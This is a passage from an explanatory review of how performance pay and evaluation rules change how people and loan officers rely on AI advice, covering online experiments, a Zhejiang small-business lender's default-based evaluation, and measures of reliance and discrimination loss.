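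Restricting the bonus to uncertain predictions, as in the dynamic group, wouldn't remove the tilt toward approving. The lender would naturally offer the bonus near the cut-off, where a check is most likely to change the decision, but a small extra payment for approving is also enough to change the decision there without a check. The lender could remove the tilt by adding a penalty in the same proportion, so that a correct override earned an extra $50 and a wrong one cost an extra $250. Her cut-off would then return to 16.7%, and the bonus and penalty together would only raise the stakes on loans where she disagrees with the AI.

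Yin and colleagues propose another remedy, for workers who label data with an AI's help. The employer plants some cases with known answers, makes the AI's output wrong on them, and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it. In the simple version of their model, planting one case in twenty with a $10 bonus makes the worker catch half of the AI's errors, whether the AI is wrong 20% of the time or 0.2% of the time. In their tests, they assumed how workers would respond to the bonus rather than observing it.

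A lender could build planted files from old applications, much as Cole and colleagues did in India when they paid officers based on loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Because the lender would know the answer, it could reward an officer for correctly rejecting an applicant as well as for correctly approving one. The planted error would have to be one that an officer could find, such as an income figure that contradicts the bank statements. Planting a loan that defaulted despite a low predicted risk would reward luck, since some low-risk borrowers always default. The method would also work only for the part of the job that officers do on paper. An officer who interviews every applicant would recognize a file with no applicant behind it, and the method would not reward her for the soft information she collects in interviews.

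## Whether larger or unequal rewards change how often people follow AI advice

Paying people for accuracy made them rely more on an AI in one large experiment and less in another. In a third, participants who earned twice as much for one kind of correct answer as for the other answered the same way as the other participants. These experiments were about apartment prices, films and criminal defendants, so their results may not apply to loans. But they assigned pay at random and recorded how people used the advice, which few lending studies have done.

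### Twice as much for one kind of correct answer

For pay to match a lender's profit, the penalty for a default has to be larger than the reward for a repayment. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, tested whether people helped by an AI respond to unequal rewards. Participants read descriptions of defendants sentenced in Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be arrested again within three years. They first answered without the AI, then saw its estimated probability and yes-or-no prediction, and could revise their answer. After 15 cases without rewards for accuracy, they judged 15 more under one of three payment rules, all of which paid nothing for wrong answers.

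| Payment rule | Correctly predicting re-arrest | Correctly predicting no re-arrest | Risk above which predicting re-arrest pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | $0.27 | $0.27 | 50% |
| Re-arrest pays more | $0.36 | $0.18 | 33% |
| No re-arrest pays more | $0.18 | $0.36 | 67% |

The last column uses the same kind of calculation as the break-even default risk. A participant who believed an AI estimate of 45% should have predicted re-arrest under the second rule and no re-arrest under the other two.

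Before seeing the advice, participants predicted re-arrest about equally often under all three payment rules, in 57% to 59% of cases. Fogliato and colleagues found no evidence that the payment rule affected how often people's predictions matched the AI's, how often people switched after disagreeing with it, or how far they moved their probability estimates towards its estimate. The analysis covers 493 people, because 369 of the original 862 failed the attention checks.

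Few participants seem to have misunderstood the rewards. Every case included a reminder of them, 90% of participants reported them correctly at the end, and excluding the other 10% made no difference. It is less clear whether participants knew how to earn the most. About six of the 15 defendants were re-arrested, so under the third rule a participant could earn $3.24 by answering "no re-arrest" every time, while matching the AI's 66% accuracy on both kinds of defendant would earn only about $2.85. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that participants may not have noticed that they would probably earn more by giving the same answer every time.

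The rewards may also have been too small. The rewards for the two kinds of correct answer differed by 18 cents, about a minute's pay for these participants. In the experiment with Indian loan officers, the high-powered contract made catching a bad loan worth 100 rupees, or about 48 minutes' pay, and the officers changed how they worked. Fogliato and colleagues raised the rewards for their main experiment because their pilot on predictions of loan repayment had also found no effect of incentives, though they give no figures for the pilot.

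Even if participants had understood the payment rules perfectly, this experiment couldn't have shown much about larger stakes. The two rewards average 27 cents under every rule, so the rules changed how pay was split between the two predictions but left the stakes almost the same. Unequal rewards might reduce reliance on the AI, although Fogliato and colleagues expected them to increase it. Under the second rule, a participant who completely trusts the AI's 45% estimate of re-arrest risk earns more on average by predicting re-arrest, which means overriding the AI's yes-or-no prediction.

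### More weight on an accurate AI

In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, almost 1,500 participants estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Some earned a fixed amount, some earned more for better estimates, and some competed with other participants in a tournament. About two thirds of the participants saw an algorithm's estimate after making their own and could then revise it. The researchers measured reliance by the weight *w* that people gave the advice, where 1 means adopting it completely.

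Among people who received ordinary AI advice, performance pay raised the weight they gave that advice by 0.14 on the first apartment and by about 0.09 on the others. Tournament pay raised it by 0.05 to 0.07, although the increase on the first apartment could be due to chance.

Other participants learned that the algorithm also drew on the judgment of five human experts. On fixed pay, they gave its advice more weight than people with ordinary AI advice did. Performance pay raised that weight by only 0.03 to 0.05. Perhaps people on fixed pay discounted the ordinary advice because they distrusted it, and either performance pay or the mention of experts could reduce that distrust.

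Giving the algorithm more weight was the right response because its estimates were far more accurate than the participants'. The best combination of the two would have put about 94% of the weight on the algorithm's estimate. Performance pay still did not significantly improve people's final estimates, but an improvement would have been hard to detect. Judging by how accuracy varied with reliance across participants, putting a tenth more weight on the advice would reduce the average error by less than the margin of statistical noise.

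Performance pay also led people to spend about six seconds longer on their own first estimate of each apartment, without making it more accurate, and hardly any longer on the final one. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an early abstract of the experiment by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, contrasts its result with studies by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990), in which financial incentives seemed to encourage unproductive effort at the expense of using the algorithm. In the Vienna experiment, people made the unproductive effort but still relied more on the algorithm.

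### Less use of an AI that is usually wrong

The opposite reaction appears in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that one language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. (The stronger models they checked got many of them right.)

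Three of the five experiments, with 2,508 people in total, varied the stakes. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. For the others, answers did not affect pay. In Studies 2 and 3, people with access to the AI chose whether to consult it on each question. In Study 4, its answer appeared automatically.

Stakes made people consult the AI less, though they still did so most of the time. The average number of requests fell from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. Stakes also changed the answers. The table below gives shares of all questions, with the figure without stakes first in each cell and the figure with stakes second.

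| | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 27.6% → 33.4% | 10.0% → 17.3% | 17.3% → 21.1% | 1.4% → 1.8% |
| Study 3 | 27.8% → 26.9% | 10.5% → 16.0% | 31.7% → 40.7% | 1.7% → 7.8% |
| Study 4 | 27.1% → 27.1% | 7.2% → 14.3% | 34.5% → 39.3% | 1.2% → 7.1% |

Incentives raised accuracy among people with AI advice in all three studies, but among people without it only in Study 2. In one sentence about Study 4, the paper reports the reverse, that incentives improve accuracy specifically when AI advice is *unavailable*. This is evidently a slip, since it contradicts the figures and the paper's own text elsewhere.

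Without stakes, people with AI advice scored about what they would have scored by copying it. The researchers showed one of three stored AI answers to each question, and counted two of the 18 stored answers, a green turtle and a white uniform, as correct. Someone who copied every answer would therefore get about 11% right on average, and participants got between 7% and 10.5%. The improvement with stakes probably came from people who answered for themselves, which in Study 4 meant overriding an AI answer they couldn't avoid seeing. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether these people remembered the film or looked the answer up elsewhere.

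The accuracy results were exploratory. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted in advance that stakes would make people decline more often and that AI advice would weaken this effect, but AI advice did not weaken it in any of the three studies. How clearly they presented the payment rule may have mattered more. In Study 2 they explained it once, and stakes hardly changed how often people with AI advice declined. In Studies 3 and 4 they repeated it with every question, and about 6% more of the answers became refusals. They had also stopped asking people to rate their confidence, so the reminders may not fully explain the increase.

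Stakes didn't bring people close to the most profitable policy. Under this payment rule, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 3, people with both AI advice and stakes were wrong on about 76% of questions, which works out to a loss of 36 cents over the six questions. They would have done better to decline every question. People with stakes but no AI lost only about three cents.

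The participants' confidence helps explain why they kept answering. In Study 2, those with AI advice and stakes rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 38 for people with stakes and no AI. If a person thinks she is 74% likely to be right, it makes sense for her to answer. A loan officer who overestimates the AI's accuracy could make the same mistake even if her pay matched the lender's interests perfectly, because rewarding good decisions doesn't correct that overestimate.

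### Losing part of a bonus for each mistake

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) had earlier presented performance pay as a possible loss. In its first experiment, 85 online workers judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Forty of them expected fixed pay, and the other 45 expected to lose money for mistakes. On half of the reviews, they expected that each mistake would take $0.80 from a $2 bonus. On the rest, each would take $0.10 from a $1 bonus.

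Haduong and Smith conclude that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high, but the evidence is weak. On the high-stakes reviews, people switched to correct advice more often than the fixed-pay group did. On the low-stakes reviews, they were worse than the fixed-pay group at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Both differences are tiny. For the first, the reported effect size means that a random result from the high-stakes group would beat one from the fixed-pay group only about 2 percentage points more often than it would lose. A difference that small among 85 people shouldn't be statistically significant, so the reported *p*-value of 0.008 presumably comes from counting each person's decisions as independent observations.

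A second experiment, with 76 people, added explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's prediction. The benefit of high stakes was no longer significant, and people on the low-stakes reviews were again worse at resisting bad advice.

Accuracy was 48% or 49% in every group, no better than guessing. Haduong and Smith had picked reviews on which the AI was wrong about half of the time, so following it more often wouldn't have helped, and the participants had little skill at the task themselves. Three mistakes were also enough to lose the whole high-stakes bonus, and someone guessing on eight reviews would make at least three about 86% of the time. Further mistakes then couldn't reduce their pay, as with a loan officer whose bonus has already fallen to zero. But participants received no feedback, so they could only suspect that they had lost the bonus.

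### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how good the AI was. Pay for accuracy moved people towards the algorithm in the Vienna experiment, where it was far better than they were, and away from the AI in the film experiments, where it was nearly always wrong. Chan's repayment bonus made people ask for the AI's prediction more often, which fits this pattern because the prediction separated a very safe borrower from a very risky one. Pay for repayment might therefore make loan officers follow a lender's AI more if it predicts defaults well and they know this.

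The effort-cost model can't explain the Vienna result, because following the AI takes no effort in that model and larger stakes never make people follow it more often. The order of the steps may explain the result. The Vienna participants had already made an estimate, so ignoring the advice was easy and using it meant thinking again. In the film experiments, copying the AI was easier than searching one's memory. Larger stakes may make people less willing to settle for the easy option, whichever it is. At the Zhejiang lender, where the AI's report comes first, following the AI is probably the easy option. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the order.

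Extra effort also has to be able to improve the answer. Some people could presumably remember the colour of a uniform if they tried, but the participants who spent longer on apartment prices made no better first estimates. Extra effort seems to help somewhat with loan files, judging by the modest and uncertain gains from high-powered pay in India.

The size of the rewards does not fully explain their effect. In the film experiments, a 20-cent difference between a right and a wrong answer changed people's behaviour. In the re-arrest experiment, a correct answer was worth between 18 and 36 cents, and changing the payment rule had no detectable effect. But every participant in the re-arrest experiment already had a financial reason to be accurate, while the film experiments compared having money at stake with having none. People may respond more to having any money at stake than to a change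 in how a similar amount is divided.

Feedback had a clearer effect than pay in the re-arrest experiment. During the first 15 cases, Fogliato and colleagues told some participants after each case whether the defendant had been re-arrested. They also varied how often the AI agreed with participants on the difficult cases. In the group where it usually disagreed, people who had received feedback later matched its predictions 66% of the time, compared with 76% for those who hadn't. The AI was only 66% accurate, and seeing its many mistakes may have made people less willing to follow it, even though their own predictions on the difficult cases had been right only 45% of the time.

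A loan officer paid on repayment also learns from her pay how her loans turned out. Suppose she approves 100 applicants to whom the AI gives a 5% risk of default, and five of them default. The AI's estimate was exactly right for the group, but she loses $250 five times on loans it had recommended, and she never learns when it was right to advise rejecting someone. Pay for repayment could make her more likely to discount an accurate AI over time, even if it made her follow the AI more at first. Experiments in which people assess only ten apartments or 15 defendants are too short to rule this out.

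### How researchers pay participants

These explanations are hard to test against the wider literature because researchers pay participants in so many different ways. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which online workers made decisions with an AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus and eight didn't mention payment at all. As far as the papers show, participants in nearly half of the studies had no bonus to gain from a good decision, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what people do when their pay depends on the outcome.

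The bonuses create very different incentives. In one study, participants earned $5 if their accuracy exceeded 65%. In another, they earned 5 cents for each correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Under the first rule, participants who are sure they will pass 65%, or sure they won't, gain nothing by checking one more case. Under the second, a correct prediction always leaves them 7 cents better off than a wrong one. Finding that a bonus under the first rule had no effect therefore wouldn't show that people ignore money.

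Researchers rarely explain how they chose payment amounts, and only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how payment might have affected the results. The few studies that deliberately varied rewards had conflicting results. One found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model. Kaur and colleagues note that these studies used different tasks and measured different things.

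Only five papers discuss how researchers told participants about the payment rule. In one, researchers said that at least the top half would earn a bonus, then paid it to everyone. Haduong and Smith also gave all their participants the same $5 bonus, including those who had expected to lose money for mistakes. Online workers who have been through several such studies may stop believing that their performance affects their pay, and later experiments would then underestimate the effect of a real incentive.

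Kaur and colleagues also consider paying participants more for being right when the AI is wrong. This would discourage blind reliance, but it would reward the behaviour that many of these studies are trying to measure. Similarly, if researchers pay loan officers for correctly overriding an AI, the results won't show what the officers would do on the pay a lender offers.

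## A lender that began judging its loan officers on defaults

On July 1, 2024, the small-business lender in Zhejiang began counting defaults when it evaluated its loan officers. The change usefully complements the online experiments because these officers were professionals who decided on real loans every day after seeing an AI's recommendation. After July, officers added more profit where they used soft information and lost less where they had a tie to the borrower, but they lost more on borrowers with several debts and at busy times of day. Chen and colleagues conclude that judging officers on defaults reduces conflicts of interest but makes algorithm aversion and fatigue more costly. The evidence is better for the reduction in conflicts of interest than for the higher costs, and we can't tell from either finding whether officers followed the AI more often.

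### What the new evaluation rewarded

The officers earned a fixed salary and a bonus. Before July 2024 the company had no formal evaluation policy, but officers who approved more loans were likely to get a larger bonus. Under the new policy, half of the evaluation depended on approvals and half on the default rate of the past year's loans. According to Chen and colleagues, approving bad loans would now reduce an officer's future pay. They don't give the bonus formula or any amounts, so readers can't calculate the highest default risk at which officers still had a financial reason to approve a loan.

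Because the policy uses a default rate, the effect of a new loan depends on the officer's earlier loans. If she has approved *N* loans and a share *d* of them default, approving another borrower with default risk *p* changes her expected default rate by

$$\frac{p-d}{N+1}$$

Approving an applicant with a 15% risk of default raises the expected default rate of an officer whose loans default 10% of the time, and lowers it for an officer whose loans default 20% of the time. The second officer improves on both halves of her evaluation by approving him, whether or not the lender makes money. A single loan also has little effect on the rate. If an officer with 792 loans and a 10% default rate approves someone with a 30% risk, her expected rate rises by only about 0.025 percentage points.

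The policy seems to leave out the interest rate and the size of the loan, both of which affect the lender's profit. It also stops counting a loan a year after approval, although the average loan term was almost 25 months. An officer could therefore still do well under the new evaluation with unprofitable loans, although it was closer to the lender's interests than counting approvals alone.

### Measuring what an officer adds

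To judge the officers' decisions, Chen and colleagues compare the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the lender would have earned on the AI's terms:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{profit on officer's terms} - \text{estimated profit on AI's terms}}{\text{amount the borrower drew}}$$

Profit is the present value of everything the borrower paid, including any money recovered after a default, minus the amount lent.

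In the researchers' example, the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer granted 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 and repaid it within the year, which earned the lender 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's credit line was half the size of the officer's, the researchers assume the borrower would have drawn half as much under it, or 50,000 yuan, which would have earned the lender 3,491. The officer's decision therefore earned the lender 2,442 yuan more than the AI's recommendation would have, or 2.44% of the amount drawn.

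Across 18,490 loans, the average was 0.209%, or about 200 yuan for every 100,000 lent. The standard deviation was 6.164%, about 30 times the average, and half of the loans fell between −1.8% and 3.6%. How far the officer departed from the AI's proposed loan amount accounts for 37% of this variation. Adding the interest rate, the term and whether she overrode a rejection brings this to 42%.

### Before and after July 2024

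Chen and colleagues then look for loan features associated with a larger or smaller contribution from the officer. They compare each officer's loans with one another, adjusting for the month and the borrower's industry. The figures below are in percentage points of the amount drawn, so 0.46 means 460 yuan more per 100,000. The last column gives the reported *p*-value for the difference between the two halves of the year, which cover 11,375 and 7,115 loans.

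| Feature of the loan | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soft information** | | | | |
| Long note by the officer | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Note on business prospects | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Note on family support | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Note explaining lawsuits or unusual cash flows | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
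| **Conflicts of interest** | | | | |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 | 0.01 |
| Customer officer in a remote province | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 | 0.002 |
| Officer behind on approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 | 0.04 |
| **Possible algorithm aversion** | | | | |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 | 0.02 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 | 0.08 |
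| **Possible fatigue** | | | | |
| Approved at peak hours | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.004 |
| Approved around a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 | 0.11 |

The result for borrowers from the officer's own province is the most persuasive. The company assigns applications at random, so officers can't choose these borrowers, and the loss on their loans fell by about four fifths after July. The size of the fall is uncertain because, in another draft of the paper, only 5% of loans went to such borrowers, which would leave about 350 loans in the second half of the year.

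Customer officers, who prepare the applications, may want to make a borrower look better than he is. Loan officers are supposed to assess the customer officers but seldom visit those in four remote provinces. Loans from these provinces also did less badly after July. A loan officer with defaults on her record has a reason to be more careful about applications from colleagues she can't easily check.

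Officers who were behind on approvals did worse after July than before. Chen and colleagues count an officer as behind if she had approved fewer loans that day than the median for the same hours in the previous week. The new policy may have put more pressure on these officers, because it formally made the number of approvals half of their evaluation. Volume pay causes a similar problem, and counting defaults did not remove it.

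Notes on family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains after July, while other kinds of soft information showed little sign of change. Officers who knew that defaults would count may have looked harder for reasons to trust a borrower. They may also have written their notes differently. An officer who used to mention a helpful son in passing might now mention him only when his support affected her decision. The average gain on loans with such notes would then rise even if she made the same decisions as before.

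### Did the new evaluation cause these changes?

The policy applied to all the officers at once, while they were still getting used to the AI. Chen and colleagues leave out loans from the second half of 2023 because officers probably needed time to learn to work with its recommendations, but some of that learning may have continued into 2024. Around the same time, the company separated departments. If this changed how loan officers dealt with customer officers, it could explain part of the improvement on loans from remote provinces.

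The loans in the two halves of the year may not be comparable either. The researchers dropped 6,791 of the 28,198 loans approved in 2024 because some of the borrowers' drawings had not yet matured when they collected the data. This probably removed more of the later loans, which had less time to mature, and left the second half with an unusually large share of short drawings. The long Chinese New Year break also falls in the first half and the National Day break in the second, so a change in the holiday effect could be seasonal.

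Some of the differences are also weaker than their *p*-values suggest. A rough calculation from the published *t*-statistics, treating the two halves as independent, puts the changes for same-province borrowers, remote provinces and peak hours at three standard errors or more. The changes for officers who were behind and for document requests come to only about 1.3 or 1.4, which could easily be chance. (The same officers worked in both halves, and the published tests may take this into account.)

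Splitting January to June in two would show whether the loss on same-province borrowers was already shrinking in the spring. If it was, the July policy would be a less likely cause. Keeping a random half of the officers on the old system for a few months would have been a stronger test.

The tables also don't show how default rates, the share of approved loans that the AI had rejected, or officers' average contribution to profit changed after July, which are the results a lender would most want to know. Chen and colleagues expected officers to become more conservative after July, but their analysis adjusts for the month. This removes any overall rise or fall and leaves only differences between kinds of loan, so officers could have started following the AI much more often without the reported results showing it.

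### Problems with the assumed profit

The estimated profit on the AI's terms depends on how much the borrower would have drawn. In the earlier example, the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan, exactly the amount the borrower drew, so he could have drawn the same amount on the AI's terms, at a higher interest rate. The lender would then have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's terms would have reduced its profit by 1.05% of the loan instead of increasing it by 2.44%.

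Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by saying that people tend to borrow more when their limit is higher. They also repeat the analysis assuming that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the AI's limit if it was high enough. The three conflicts of interest are still associated with lower profit, but only two of the five soft-information measures and one of the four measures of aversion and fatigue remain statistically significant. Much of the apparent value of soft information therefore depends on officers using it to offer more credit and borrowers drawing more as a result.

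The officers' estimated contribution also depends on the interest rate assumed for applicants whom the AI recommended rejecting. The main analysis replaces the AI's proposed rate with the average rate on loans approved in the previous month. Another draft uses the AI's proposed rate, which raises the estimated profit on the AI's terms from 12,109 to 13,377 yuan per loan. That is more than the 13,153 yuan the officers earned, so their average contribution falls to −0.495%. It is therefore unclear whether the officers added or lost money on average. The comparisons between kinds of loan are less sensitive to the choice of rate.

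The estimate also assumes that the AI's terms would have led to the same default outcome as the officer's. Miao Liu of Boston College, in a discussion of Chen and colleagues, calls this the most troubling assumption because it implies that the AI's terms have no effect on default risk. Suppose an officer doubles the AI's proposed loan of 100,000 yuan, the borrower draws all of it and defaults, and the lender loses half, or 100,000 yuan. The estimate assigns a loss of 50,000 yuan to the AI's smaller loan, so the officer's contribution is −25%. But if the borrower could have repaid the smaller loan, earning the lender 7,000 yuan, her contribution was −53.5%. When the larger loan causes the default, as in this example, the method misses about half of the damage.

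The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans, and following those recommendations would have meant making no loan at all. The estimate is calculated as if the same borrower had still received a loan, and had repaid or defaulted just as he did in reality. Suppose an officer overrides a rejection and grants the amount the AI had proposed at about the average rate, and the lender loses 50,000 yuan when the borrower defaults. Her measured contribution is close to zero, even though rejecting him would have saved the full 50,000. The measure is therefore reasonable for judging changes to a loan's terms, but it can't show whether an officer was right to override a rejection.

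To check their assumption about defaults, Chen and colleagues repeat their analysis on only the 15,513 loans without a default and find broadly similar results. The assumption is therefore less likely to explain the overall pattern. But this check can't show whether officers got better at avoiding defaults, which was the purpose of the new policy.

The study also covers only approved loans, and Liu considers how this might bias each result. The omission probably exaggerates the value of soft information, because officers approve borrowers they have heard something good about. It may understate the harm from conflicts of interest, since the missing rejections are likely to come from stricter officers. The direction of the bias is unclear for algorithm aversion, because an officer who distrusts the AI might approve people it would reject or reject people it would approve, and only the first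 kind of decision appears in the data.

This also affects the comparison over time. If officers became stricter after July, they may have turned down the weakest applicants from their own province. The remaining applicants would then look better even if officers were as generous to them as before. The lender would still benefit, but from rejecting more people rather than from setting better terms.

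Liu suggests looking separately at loans that both the AI and the officer approved, where the officer changed only the terms. One draft of the paper reports such an analysis of 7,227 loans. Notes on family support were still associated with higher profit and debts elsewhere with lower profit, but the loss on same-province borrowers shrank to 0.49 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Favouritism seems to have reduced profit mainly on loans where officers overrode the AI's rejection, and the profit estimate is least reliable for those loans.

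### Distrust of the AI, or difficult loans?

Some of the officers may well have distrusted the AI. In their slides, Chen and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion with the remark that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." But the study did not directly measure how much officers trusted the AI's risk predictions. The researchers infer aversion from two features of a loan, and both have other plausible explanations.

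One factor is that the borrower already has loans from other institutions. Chen and colleagues reason that the AI handles such cases better, so an officer who trusted it would leave its terms alone. But an officer might also change the terms because she misjudged how the debts combine. In another draft, the researchers use the same variable to measure how complex the application is, and treat the result as evidence of limited mental capacity. Both explanations fit the data, but Liu's own 2022 study of a small-business lender in China supports the second. It found that a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers who used fewer pieces of hard information and favoured the most noticeable ones.

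The loss could also arise if officers treated all borrowers alike. Suppose they double the AI's proposed amount for everyone, and borrowers with several debts default more often. Doubling a loan earns extra interest if the borrower repays and loses extra principal if the borrower defaults, so the officers' contribution will be lower for borrowers with several debts.

The other feature is a request for documents that the AI has already processed, such as a business licence or bank statements. An officer might make such a request out of distrust of the AI, but also because they suspect a forged statement or want to ask the applicant about a particular payment. Paying officers on repayment is supposed to encourage this kind of checking. In the field experiment that Tian Lu described to Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question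 the AI's recommendations, so scrutiny is not in itself a sign of bias.

Officers also seem to ask for these documents when they have little other information. They ask less often on loans with a referral or notes on family support, business prospects or past problems. When Chen and colleagues include all the features in one analysis, the loss associated with a request falls from 0.48 to 0.20 percentage points and is no longer statistically significant. Much of the loss may therefore reflect a lack of soft information about the borrower.

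These points don't make algorithm aversion unlikely, but they weaken the claim that the new evaluation made it worse. The larger losses after July show that officers did worse on loans with these features, relative to their other loans, but that could happen without more officers distrusting the AI. An officer newly accountable for defaults might request documents mainly for the applicants who worry her most, and those loans would do worse even if her requests improved every decision.

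The evidence on fatigue has a similar weakness. Officers approve the most loans in the peak hours, 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon. They start work at eight, so a poor decision at half past ten is more likely to come from haste than from a long day. Many officers stay for a free dinner at five and then work a couple more hours. If tiredness were the cause, these evening decisions should be among the worst, but the researchers don't report them separately. Haste would also fit the pressure to approve as many loans as colleagues do.

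### Car loans with and without a human underwriter

A lender can see how an AI's lending decisions turn out, rather than guess, by letting it decide some loans alone. *Rise of the Machines* studied 140,000 car loan applications that a lender had randomly assigned to human or machine underwriting, which produced real repayments and defaults for both groups. The machine's loans had higher interest rates and defaulted less often.

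*Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results fell sharply, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. The underwriters were assessing loans in place of the machine, not deciding whether to accept its recommendation, so a refusal to take its advice can't explain their difficulty with complex loans. This is another reason to doubt that the losses on indebted borrowers in Zhejiang show algorithm aversion.

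The machine's lead was larger where a conflict of interest was likely. Chen and colleagues describe this conflict as an incentive to underprice loans to win borrowers from competing lenders. In a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Sasha Indarte of the Wharton School asks whether the machine did better because of its incentives or because it processed information better. The experiment varied who underwrote the loan but not how underwriters were paid, so it can't measure the two effects separately. The distinction matters to a lender considering a change in pay, because pay aligned with the lender's interests might stop an underwriter from underpricing a loan but won't enable her to combine dozens of risk factors as well as a machine does.

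### More freedom to depart from a credit model

Costello and colleagues tested the opposite change, giving lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's advice. The 428 lenders in their experiment were suppliers that let business customers pay later, an arrangement called trade credit. A company called Credit2B gave them a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. Starting November 30, 2018, a random half of the lenders could also raise or lower the recommended limit with a slider, which they were told to use when they had private information.

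The slider gave lenders more freedom, but not complete freedom. Lenders already departed from the recommended limit by 62% on average, although their employers' rules kept some of them close to it. Over the following three months, this departure grew 18% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. Those with the slider didn't lend more in total, but they made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit from the safest customers towards riskier ones.

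*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) summarizes the results, reporting that late payments fell further and sales orders grew more after these departures. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. Costello and colleagues found that extra discretion made no detectable difference to credit risk for customers about whom the model had more data. This agrees with the more reliable part of the Zhejiang evidence, in which officers did best when they knew something about the borrower that was hard to put into data.

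Where suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider ended up with worse credit risk but won more future orders. Costello and colleagues could not observe the lenders' incentives, so they can't say how much of this was deliberate. It may have been profitable, because a supplier also makes money on the goods it sells and can accept some late payments in return for more orders. A firm that judged its credit staff only on late payments would discourage them from doing so. The Zhejiang lender avoided this by also counting approvals, but it counted a barely profitable loan the same as a very profitable one.

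## Measuring decision quality, and improving it without changing pay

Suppose an AI gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 loan applications, and two loan officers, Ana and Ben, each override it 20 times. Ana overrides 15 wrong recommendations and 5 right ones, so she makes 90 correct decisions. Ben overrides 4 wrong recommendations and 16 right ones, so he makes 68. Both follow the AI 80% of the time, but Ben would have made 80 correct decisions if he had never overridden it. Choosing his 20 overrides at random would have given him 68 on average.

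Someone who follows this AI on 80 applications could make anywhere from 60 to 100 correct decisions. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues make the same point in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), using an AI that is right two thirds of the time. People who follow it two thirds of the time could be right in all cases or in only a third of them. So if a repayment bonus makes officers follow the AI more often, that alone doesn't show whether their decisions improved.

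### How often, and on which loans

Guo and colleagues calculate one loss for following the AI too often or too rarely, and another for following it on the wrong loans. Both losses arise only on applications where the officer's first judgment differs from the AI's.

Suppose Ana and Ben both initially disagree with the AI on the same 40 applications. On the other 60 they agree with it, and are right 56 times. In 20 of the 40 disputed files, a document contradicts the data that the AI used, and the officers' own judgment is right in 15 of these. In the other 20 nothing looks odd, and their own judgment is right in only one. Four quantities then describe an officer's performance:

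- $R_\varnothing$ is the better result of always following the AI (80 correct) and always following one's own judgment (72 correct), so it is 80.
- $R$ is the result of an ideally rational person, who would trust her own judgment on the files with a contradiction and the AI on the rest. She would get 56 + 15 + 19 = 90.
- $R^m$ is the best result available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the officer does.
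- $B$ is the officer's actual result.

The losses are

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

Discrimination here means telling good advice from bad. Dividing each loss by $R - R_\varnothing$, which is 10 in this example, expresses it as a share of the most that combining the two judgments could add. The table includes a third officer, Carla, who overrides the AI on only eight of the files with a contradiction. Six of those overrides are right.

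| Officer | Overrides | Correct decisions | Best possible with that many overrides | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 20 | 68 | 90 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Carla | 8 | 84 | 84 | 0.6 | 0 |

Carla should override the AI more often, and telling her how often she is right on such files might be enough. Ben already overrides it the right number of times, so telling him to trust it more or less wouldn't fix his problem. A larger repayment bonus could help him if he has been skipping the documents, but it would do little if he reads them and misinterprets them.

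Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused overreliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal person would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

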